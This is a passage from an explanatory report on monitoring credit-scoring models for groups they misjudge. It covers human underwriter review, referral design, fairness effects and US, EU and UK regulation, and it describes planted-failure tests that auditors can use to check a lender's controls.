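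The underwriters also had a reason to lend too freely. They bid against other lenders for loans, and their employer imposed stricter terms on risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win bids would therefore favour risky borrowers just below that limit. Among loans just below it, the default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower for the system's loans than for the underwriters'. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank that rewarded some loan officers for the volume they lent. The default rate on those officers' loans rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no riskier on paper.

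### Car lending after the pandemic began

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, found evidence favouring human lending decisions over automated ones. The American lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen used both, and the automated share jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at certain credit scores (720 at Nissan, 660 and 700 at Volkswagen). Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are otherwise much alike, so a difference in defaults between them probably reflects how the lender made the decision.

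Khoei compared 179,968 loans made between 2018 and 2022 that were close to these thresholds. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 points more likely to default within 36 months.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Only 0.3% of loans in the sample defaulted within 12 months, and 2.7% within 36. In outline, the method divides the jump in defaults at a threshold by the jump in automation there, which was about 8.5 percentage points once Khoei controlled for other differences. A one-point jump in defaults therefore becomes an estimated effect of almost 12 points, and the division magnifies any unrelated difference at the threshold just as much. A broader comparison gave smaller estimates. Default rates at 12 months rose 1.2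 points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people, with the increase concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores.

Khoei argues that underwriters knew payment pauses and government support had inflated credit scores, and allowed for this. If so, they corrected the kind of error the invented lender's model makes about payment-holiday borrowers. The evidence is indirect. Compared with automated loans, the underwriters' loans became smaller and shorter, and covered less of the car's value. Those safer terms may explain some of the difference in defaults.

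Lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human decisions. Khoei attributes this to a shortage of underwriters, who take a long time to hire and train. A lender that wants underwriters to catch its model's mistakes in a crisis therefore needs to employ them beforehand.

### When a person can improve on the model

Underwriters can also adjust a model's output instead of replacing it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this with 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit and bought credit scores from the same firm. In late 2018, a random half received an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the model's recommended credit limit. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more in these companies' portfolios than in the others'.

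The gain came mainly from private customers with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little data. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Where several sellers competed for the same customer, the slider led to more late payment. Sellers were more likely to have written comments about customers whose limits they changed a lot, which suggests they were using their own knowledge. But the test lasted only two months, and the researchers hadn't registered these subgroups in advance.

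*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender whose officers made the final decision after reading the model's recommendation and holding a short online interview. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they improved it in 52% of cases. They did better when their comments recorded facts such as help from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse on complex applications, at busy times and when they had personal ties to the borrower. The figures cover only approved loans, so they exclude any losses the officers avoided by refusing bad ones.

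One explanation for these results is that human review helps when the reviewer knows something relevant that the model doesn't. The car lender's underwriters probably had little to go on beyond the application and the credit file. During the pandemic, underwriters could read about layoffs, and the companies with sliders dealt with their customers directly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea more directly with professional radiologists, and found that contextual information improved their performance on average, while AI predictions did not. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* describes the opposite case, in which loan officers refuse mortgages unnecessarily because they work far away and don't know the local market.

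*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examined borrowers whom Lending Club had picked at random for human verification. Reviewers charged them more than other borrowers with identical credit profiles paid, and the increases helped predict who would default, even though the researchers believe the reviewers had the same information as the model. The researchers also think some of the increases were simply caution. A cautious reviewer would be little help to returning emigrants, whom the lender already treats as too risky.

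### Which applications to refer

Many lenders refer the applications closest to the cutoff to human underwriters, but they gain little from deciding those correctly. A loan of 5,000 to someone with a true default rate of 9% earns the hypothetical lender 30, while the same loan to a returning emigrant earns 120. An application is a better candidate for review if its records could mean two very different things and an underwriter can find out which is true.

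Suppose the lender uses its 2,000 extra reviews a year on the 1,100 applications that the novelty score flags and the model would decline, and on the 600 that match the payment-holiday slice. That leaves 300 reviews for applications chosen at random, which give the lender a comparison and a small chance of finding something that neither method is designed to find. Nobody reads the 900 flagged applications that the model would approve, so the lender could miss other people whose risk the model understates.

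Each referral needs a question whose answer could change the decision:

| Pattern in the records | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap in credit activity, few accounts | Where were you living? | Credit report or bank statements from that country |
| Balance unchanged for months, no missed payment | Did the lender agree to a pause? | Statements showing whether full payments have resumed |
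| New employer, same job and salary | Did your employer change its name? | Payslips from before and after the change |
| Latest payslip well above earlier bank deposits | Is this your usual pay? | Twelve months of bank statements |

Suppose 440 of the 550 flagged emigrants the model would decline can produce a clean foreign credit report and 110 can't. If 5% of the first group would default and 10% of the second, the average is still 6%. Approving the 440 would earn 66,000, or 60 for each of the 1,100 reviews. Approving the other 110 would add nothing on average, because their default rate is at the cutoff. Underwriters can therefore use the credit report to identify the applicants worth approving.

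### Recording a judgement before showing the prediction

An underwriter who sees the model's prediction first may simply move towards it. Researchers measure this as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51, and time pressure seemed to increase that weight. Suppose an underwriter reads an emigrant's file and correctly estimates a 6% default rate, then sees the model's estimate of 15.5%. With a weight of 0.51, the underwriter's final estimate is 6 + 0.51 × 9.5, or 10.8%, and the underwriter declines an applicant whose actual risk is well below the cutoff.

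People don't always defer this much. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which algorithmic advice changed only 7% of participants' predictions. The lender should measure the effect among its own staff, and it can do so with a procedure that records both estimates:

1. The underwriter reads the file without the model's prediction and obtains the extra evidence.
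2. The underwriter records a decision, an estimated default rate and the fact that mattered most.
3. The software reveals the model's prediction and the main reasons for it.
4. The underwriter makes the final decision and explains any change.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which used a loan-approval task, describes this two-stage design as widely adopted in research. Underwriters may still defer to the model in the last step, but the lender can later check whether their first or final estimates were closer to actual repayment. Mixing in the 300 random applications also helps, because otherwise underwriters could guess from a referral alone that the model had probably declined the applicant.

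Showing underwriters the model's reasons can help or mislead them. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluation, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that people improved decisions when they overrode the algorithm in the few cases where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons made people more selective about when to override, though not much more likely to do so, and they wrongly rejected fewer good applicants. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. But *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that a standard kind of explanation, used alone, tended to pull people's estimates of sale prices towards the AI's. Showing underwriters the reasons only after they have made a first judgement should reduce this pull and keep some of the benefit.

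### Turning repeated reasons into a named situation

Chen and colleagues could link officers' comments to profit because they had sorted the comments by subject. A lender can do the same each month with its override log, if the log has a short list of standard reasons and a free-text box. The free text matters most for hidden edge cases, because a new situation has no standard reason yet.

The lender can set a simple rule, such as naming a situation once the same fact appears in ten files from at least three underwriters. Requiring three underwriters helps prevent the lender from naming a situation based on one person's belief. The 18 overrides that mentioned years abroad would probably meet this rule within six months. An analyst would then write a definition, such as "lived abroad for at least two of the past five years", and count how many past applications might fit it.

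A reason that underwriters repeat can also be a shared prejudice. If they write in ten files that seasonal workers are unreliable, the lender should test that suspicion against repayment records before adding it to its rules.

Underwriters may also disagree with each other. The lender can measure how much by giving the same 100 files to two of them. Suppose each approves half of the files and they agree on 70. Since they would agree on about 50 by chance, their agreement beyond chance is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With so much disagreement, an applicant's result depends heavily on who reads the file. If the two underwriters review the disputed files together, they may find that only one of them asked for a foreign credit report.

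Assigning files at random also lets the lender compare underwriters fairly. *Man and machine* cites research in which a subset of judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations, and some underwriters may also be much better than others. The lender should judge them by whether the applicants they approved repay and by how many of the applicants they refused later repaid other lenders, because the first measure alone would favor an underwriter who refuses every difficult case.

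### How referral can widen differences between groups

Referring only the cases a model is unsure about can help some groups more than others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites a 2021 observation by Jones and colleagues that such rules may refer some groups disproportionately. *Unequal Uncertainty* adds that these rules can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, and may lower accuracy for the groups a model already judges least accurately.

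This happens when a model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose the invented lender's model wrongly declined 2,000 ordinary applicants as well as the 800 emigrants. Of the ordinary applicants, 1,600 have predictions between 10% and 12%, but only 100 of the emigrants do. If the lender refers everyone in that range and underwriters correct half of the mistakes in it, wrong declines fall by 40% among ordinary applicants and by about 6% among emigrants. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them is wider.

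Choosing cases by unfamiliarity has a different drawback. The group that gets more reviews also waits longer, and its decisions depend more on who reads the file. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that, under British law, withholding uncertain predictions from reviewers is harder to justify than showing them with a warning, partly because a withheld prediction may contain useful information. A lender can keep that information by showing the prediction after the reviewer's first judgement, but applicants still wait longer.

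People can also make a disparity worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which judges received recommendations based on risk scores. The judges overrode these recommendations in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

The lender should therefore compare referral rates, waiting times, withdrawals and final decisions across groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would rather not serve. Withdrawals matter because these applicants may give up while they wait, without the lender ever formally refusing them.

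Unequal referral rates don't always indicate a fault. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a model that predicted pupils' answers withheld 15–18% of its predictions for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older pupils had harder questions. Setting a separate threshold for each group would equalise the rates, but it could also send easy cases to review and leave hard ones to the model. Any comparison of referral rates should include small subgroups because, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), confidence-based rules affect them disproportionately.

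### Correcting the model for returning emigrants

A referral system limits the damage while the lender collects evidence. For the emigrants, the whole process could look like this:

| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Staff list returning emigrants, and a constructed application gets a prediction of 15.7% |
| Months 1–6 | Underwriters override 18 of 25 referred cases and mention years abroad |
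| Month 7 | The lender names the situation and starts to ask applicants with long credit gaps whether they lived abroad |
| Months 8–19 | The lender grants 400 test loans to a random half of the emigrants the model declines, and underwriters review the rest |
| Month 31 | The last test loans reach twelve months, and 24 of the 400 (6%) have defaulted |

With 24 defaults, the plausible range for the true rate is about 4% to 9%, which is below the cutoff and far below the model's 15.5%. This confirms the failure, more than two and a half years after launch. The lender can respond in several ways and will probably need more than one.

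Narrowing the model's scope is the quickest fix. The lender can stop the system from declining applicants with a long credit gap and send their applications to an underwriter instead. The lender can do this in month 7, because it needs only a reasonable suspicion to act. But manual review is slow and expensive as a permanent arrangement, and it doesn't correct the model's predictions.

Adding a question addresses the cause by giving the model the field it lacked. Once answering "yes" improves an applicant's chances, some people will lie, so the lender should ask for proof. The lender also needs to store "not asked" separately from "no", or every emigrant in the older data will look like someone who never left.

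With that field, the lender can adjust emigrants' predictions without rebuilding the model. Until it has more data, giving every emigrant a prediction of 6%, their actual default rate, would be more accurate than lowering all their predictions by the same amount on the log-odds scale. This is because the details the model uses to rank other applicants don't help predict which of these emigrants will default. The model predicts an average default rate of 14% for the 1,000 emigrants, and multiplying their odds of default by 0.39 would bring the average down to 6%. But if everyone within each group starts with the same prediction, the 800 whom the model would have declined would get 6.7%, and the 200 it would have approved would get 3.3%. Both groups actually default at 6%, so the model would understate the risk of the 200, and the lender would charge them too little.

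The law may rule out such an adjustment for some groups, as it does for the race and gender correction that Coots and colleagues tested. Time abroad can be closely related to nationality or ethnic origin, so the lender should get legal advice before using it.

Retraining lets the model learn how time abroad interacts with other fields. The 400 test loans are especially valuable for this, and each is counted twice because applicants had a one-in-two chance of selection. Developers should also check how retraining changes predictions for other applicants. Suppose the old data include 500 borrowers with dormant files, of whom 75 (15%) defaulted. If 100 of the 500 were emigrants, and six of those emigrants defaulted, the other 400 had 69 defaults, a rate of 17.25%. Once the model separates the emigrants, the predicted risk for applicants like the other 400 will rise, and some may be refused a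 loan they would previously have got.

Payment-holiday borrowers need a correction in the other direction. Loans to them only break even on average, so the lender could offer smaller loans or require proof that full payments have resumed. It can't fairly raise the price of existing loans, but it can offer those borrowers help before they fall behind.

### Reconsidering people already declined

A corrected model helps only future applicants. In the first six months, the invented lender's model declined about 400 emigrants. If all 18 overrides turned declines into approvals, 382 people were still wrongly declined. The lender doesn't have their answers to the new question, but it can write to every declined applicant whom the novelty score flagged. About 550 letters would reach roughly 70% of the emigrants, though about half the letters would go to people the model may have judged correctly.

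The letter should therefore offer a review, not a loan. It can explain that the lender now considers credit history from abroad and say what evidence to send. The lender could send it in month 7, when underwriters can first assess that evidence. By month 31, most people will have borrowed elsewhere or given up. The lender should check current income and debts again, because an applicant who was wrongly declined may no longer qualify. It should not press people to borrow if they no longer need the money.

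If the model treats previous refusals or recent credit searches as warning signs, a returning emigrant who was wrongly declined will look riskier when they reapply, even after the lender has admitted the mistake. The lender should remove the refusal and the related search from its own data and, if possible, run the review without a search that other lenders can see.

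## What regulators ask for and how to test the monitoring itself

A lender's search for groups its model misjudges is mostly voluntary. US law requires lenders to give declined applicants specific reasons and forbids discrimination, but federal guidance on testing models isn't binding and doesn't recommend that banks look for groups no one has already identified. A board or examiner can test a lender's search by hiding a known failure in past data and seeing which controls find it.

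### Federal guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), describes sound practice rather than setting rules. Validation should identify a model's limitations, and the people who use the model should understand them. Banks should compare predictions with outcomes, for example through back-testing or outlier analysis, and keep checking whether the model still works as clients, products and markets change.

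The regulators don't define outlier analysis, so a bank could take it to mean a search of thousands of slices or a glance at its largest individual losses. Each bank also chooses the performance thresholds that trigger a correction. The invented lender's overall gap of 32 defaults in 60,000 loans would be within almost any threshold. The guidance doesn't discuss declined applicants, whose outcomes are missing from any such comparison.

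The regulators recommend more rigorous checks for models that matter more to the business, which makes sense for a whole model but gives little reason to look for small groups it misjudges. If every loan is $5,000, the invented lender earns about $9 million a year, by the profit figures used to set its cutoff. Misjudging the returning emigrants costs it $96,000 a year in lost profit, and misjudging the payment-holiday borrowers costs it $108,000. Each amount is only about 1% of its annual profit, but hundreds of people are refused loans or struggle with debt as a result.

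Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the invented lender lends about $300 million a year.

The guidance covers AI models that predict default. It excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reads payslips, and simple decision rules with no statistical basis. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

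### State examinations

State regulators have started to address some of these issues. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI examination framework on 16 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, the framework gives examiners opening questions, a list of documents to request and procedures for checking how a firm governs its AI, including generative AI. Supplements for non-bank lenders cover suppliers, model risk and consumer protection.

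The framework creates no new duties, and each state decides how much of it to use. It could still affect many lenders, because state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Alabama plans to use it in scheduled examinations from 2027 but told banks that it isn't a mandatory checklist (National Law Review, *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*, 2026).

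Some states have set their own expectations. Michigan's regulator expects financial firms' decisions not to be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", according to the Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A model that wrongly refuses 752 creditworthy emigrants a year is arguably inaccurate in this sense, but an examiner would need evidence about declined applicants to show that.

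### Reasons for a decline and the ban on discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to tell declined applicants the specific reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in 2026, but the summary of changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no changes to the notices that give these reasons.

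The reason given in a notice can be true even if the prediction behind it is wrong, as with the emigrants' "insufficient recent credit history". Notices help more when the recorded fact is false, because the applicant can dispute it.

The ban on discrimination has changed more. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the test. It issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that, under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or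 disadvantage people on that basis.

Returning emigrants aren't a protected group, but time abroad can be closely related to national origin, which the act protects. Under the old test, lenders had a stronger federal reason to check whether their treatment of dormant files harmed people of particular national origins. They still have that reason for home loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers unintended effects. State discrimination laws are also unchanged. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for products such as personal loans, credit cards and car finance.

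Courts may restore the test. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed another suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Lenders must follow the amended regulation unless a court rules otherwise.

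A separate CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report, so outside researchers will find it harder to notice when several lenders refuse the same kind of business for the same reason.

### European and British expectations

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, providers of these systems must use data that represent the people being assessed, look for gaps in the data and monitor the system after release. They must also identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A provider that questioned each field could probably foresee the emigrants' problem. Providers would have to find unforeseen situations through later monitoring.

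Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, arrange independent validation, and limit or adjust models that perform poorly. Its supervisory statement on this, SS1/23, is aimed at banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so many smaller lenders are outside its scope.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

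In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The official document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no wrongdoing.

The state alleged that until 30 June 2023, Earnest automatically declined non-citizens without a green card. The rule applied before they could submit a full application, so Earnest never assessed whether they could repay. The Attorney General argued that this risked discrimination by national origin.

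A rule singled out these applicants, so they weren't strictly a hidden edge case. But most of the monitoring a lender does on its model would not have detected the rule, because the applicants had no predicted default rate, no loan and no repayment record. The settlement document doesn't estimate how many would have repaid, and Earnest could not have estimated this from its own records while the rule was in force.

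The Attorney General also described poor record-keeping that would make any hidden group harder to find. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, but Earnest had no consistent way to record why. Staff who declined an application had to choose reasons from a menu that left out some of the model's inputs. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. The state alleged that Earnest designed one model at least partly to copy earlier lending decisions, which could have carried old mistakes into the new model.

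Under the settlement, Earnest must keep a list of its automatic decline rules, including their thresholds and the dates it used them. It must record each application's inputs, prediction and result, and have a way to confirm that every stated reason for a decline is accurate. It must also test its models and rules for fair-lending compliance every year. These records would be useful to any lender, but the repayment history Earnest must store covers only loans that applicants accepted.

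### Planting a known failure

A planted-failure test checks whether a lender's controls can find a mistake that the tester already knows about. Suppose the invented lender has corrected its model for both groups. A validator, someone who checks models independently of their developers, wants to know whether the lender would find the same mistakes again without being told. The test has five steps:

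1. The validator copies three years of past applications and removes everything that identifies the two groups, such as answers to the question about living abroad. A sealed list records who belongs to each group.
2. The validator restores the old errors. In each year's data, 800 of the 1,000 emigrants go back above the cutoff, and the validator hides any repayment outcomes for them. The 600 payment-holiday borrowers go back to a predicted default rate of 4%.
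3. Staff run their normal controls on the data in date order. Each repayment outcome appears only when the lender would really have learned it.
4. The validator records every alarm, its date, the applications it covers and what staff did about it.
5. Staff run the same controls on a clean copy, with the corrected predictions, without knowing which copy is which.

If an alarm also appears in the run on the clean copy, the planted error didn't cause it. It may be a false alarm or a real edge case that nobody knew about, so someone should investigate it before dismissing it.

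The validator should also decide before the test what counts as finding a group. A reasonable rule is that an alarm must cover at least half of the group, and that group members must make up at least half of the cases it covers. Otherwise, a vague alarm about "people with unusual credit files" could count as a success.

Underwriters can't take part in a replay of old data, because their notes refer to the predictions they saw at the time. To test them, the validator can add fictitious files to their usual queue and see whether they notice what the files have in common. The underwriters already know about emigrants, so these files should describe another group with a similar problem, such as sailors returning from years at sea. Managers should tell staff that these tests happen, and the software must keep the files out of real lending records and away from credit bureaus.

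The same method works for a model the lender has bought. The Federal Reserve notes that suppliers may not share a model's code or data, but a validator can plant many failures just by changing the applications the model receives.

### What each control would find

The table applies the figures from the earlier sections to both planted groups. The counts of other alarms from the override log and the slice search are new assumptions. Months run from the start of the replayed data.

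| Control | Returning emigrants | Payment-holiday borrowers | Other alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration and AUC | Missed | Missed | None |
| Population stability index and approval rate | Missed | Missed | None |
| Novelty score | 700 of 1,000 flagged each year, from the first day | 8 of 600 flagged each year, the same rate as ordinary applicants | 1,292 flags a year |
| Override log | Named in month 7 | Missed | Two other repeated reasons |
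| Early missed payments in listed slices | Missed | Found in month 9, if staff had listed the group | None |
| Slice search | Missed | Found in month 24, confirmed in month 36 | 19 slices, none confirmed |
| Test approvals, 400 at random | Missed, with only eight loans to emigrants | Not covered | None |
| Test approvals, 200 among flagged declines | Probably found in month 24 | Not covered | None |

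No single control finds both groups. If the lender stopped reading underwriters' notes, it would probably find the emigrants in month 24 instead of month 7. The validator can repeat the test with one control switched off at a time to learn which controls the lender depends on most.

The novelty score flags the same 700 emigrants in the clean copy, where the model judges them correctly, so it brings their files to a reviewer but does not detect the model's error. The slice search, in contrast, finds the payment-holiday borrowers only when the model's predictions for them are wrong.

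The result for the 200 test approvals depends on how staff analyse them. About 100 of the loans go to emigrants, and six of those borrowers default where the model predicted 15.5. Suppose the other 100 borrowers also have a 15.5% predicted default rate, and the model is right about them. The full 200 loans would then produce about 21.5 defaults instead of 31, a shortfall of 1.9 standard deviations, which an analyst could easily attribute to chance. Grouping the loans by length of credit gap would separate out the emigrants, whose shortfall is 2.6 standard deviations.

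Besides the date of detection, the validator should report how many people the error affected before the lender noticed it, and how many more it affected before anyone acted. By month 24, the lender has approved 1,200 payment-holiday borrowers, and 72 more of them will default than it expected. If staff had put the group on their watch list before launch, early missed payments would have triggered an alert in month 9, after about 450 loans.

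### How reliable the detection rate is

The result from a single planted group depends partly on chance. Defaults among the payment-holiday borrowers average 60 a year, with a standard deviation of 7.3, so in about one year in ten there would be fewer than the 51 that the slice search needs.

Smaller groups are much harder to find. With the same predicted rate of 4% and true rate of 10%, the search would find a group of 350 loans about half the time and a group of 200 about one time in seven. A validator who plants only large groups will overstate how often the search finds misjudged groups. The report should give separate detection rates for different group sizes, and for errors that overstate risk and those that understate it.

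The validator needs more than two known groups to get enough results, and can create others by altering real files. For example, the validator could delete recent missed payments from several hundred borrowers' credit files and run the model again. The model would then understate these borrowers' risk, but the controls could still detect the error from the unchanged balances. To create a group whose risk the model overstates, the validator could delete the last five years of activity from some reliable borrowers' files and hide the outcomes of everyone the model would then decline.

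If the controls find 15 of 20 planted groups, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. That is precise enough to tell useful monitoring from nearly useless monitoring, but not to show that this year's controls are slightly better than last year's. The validator should also change the planted groups each year, because developers might otherwise adjust the controls to find the familiar ones.

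### Failures the planner did not imagine

The main objection to these tests is that people can only plant failures they have thought of. If a validator defines every group by two conditions on recorded fields, a program that searches for pairs of conditions will do well. Real edge cases may be harder to detect in the data, or impossible, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high.

Having outsiders plant some of the failures partly solves the problem. Debt advisers, underwriters from another lender or community groups could describe situations the model might misjudge, without knowing which controls the lender uses, and an independent analyst could turn them into altered data. The Federal Reserve recommends that the people who challenge a model be independent enough to stay objective, and it assigns internal auditors to judge whether model controls are effective. An audit team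 could run the test and keep the sealed list of planted failures.

Suppose staff and outsiders each plant ten groups of similar size, and the controls detect nine of the staff's groups but only four of the outsiders'. The lower rate is probably the better guide to how the lender would handle a problem it didn't expect. With so few groups, though, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time even if both sets were equally easy to detect, so the lender should repeat the comparison.

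The lender can also replay failures that it once discovered by accident, perhaps through a complaint or a newspaper story. Because these failures actually happened, they're less likely than invented ones to be the kind that the controls easily catch. But replays only cover failures that someone eventually noticed, and outsiders have blind spots too. Neither approach can measure how often the lender would find a situation that leaves no trace in its data.

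### What to ask a lender for

A board member or examiner can ask for the results of these tests without running them. The table includes records that Earnest agreed to keep and evidence from the methods in earlier sections.

| Evidence to ask for | An answer that should worry the asker |
|---|---|
| Every rule that declines applicants before the model scores them, with the number declined and the reason for the rule | "Those are policy rules, so we don't test them" |
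| The dated list of situations the model might misjudge | Nobody has added to it since launch |
| Inputs, predictions and decisions for all applications | The lender keeps full records only for approved applicants |
| Outcomes for some declined applicants, from test approvals or other lenders | "The model shows that they would have defaulted" |
| The number of slices searched, the threshold for an alarm and the results on later loans | A list of findings with no record of how many slices staff tested |
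| Overrides, with reasons and later repayment | Most of the reasons are "other" |
| A comparison of stated decline reasons with the model's calculations | Staff choose from a menu that omits some of the model's inputs |
| Planted-failure results, including the misses | The controls found everything, and the people who run them chose the failures |
| The time from each alarm to a decision | Nobody is responsible for responding to alarms |
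| Tools that supply data to the model, including language models | The tools aren't on the inventory because federal guidance excludes them |

Anyone reviewing the monitoring should also ask what errors it has found. If it has confirmed none in two years, what that means depends on how likely the controls were to find an error. Suppose the model has two serious errors, and the controls detect each one independently. If they have a 75% chance of finding each error within two years, they would miss both about 6% of the time. If the chance is 10%, they would miss both 81% of the time. A lender that has never measured its detection rate can't tell how much a lack of findings should reassure it.

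Some lenders will have no findings, either because their model makes few serious errors or because they have too few loans to confirm any. They should still be able to show which suspicions they investigated, how large an error each investigation could have detected, and why they dropped each suspicion. If their records contain only monthly reports marked "no issues", the reviewer should request a planted-failure test before accepting that the model has no hidden edge cases.
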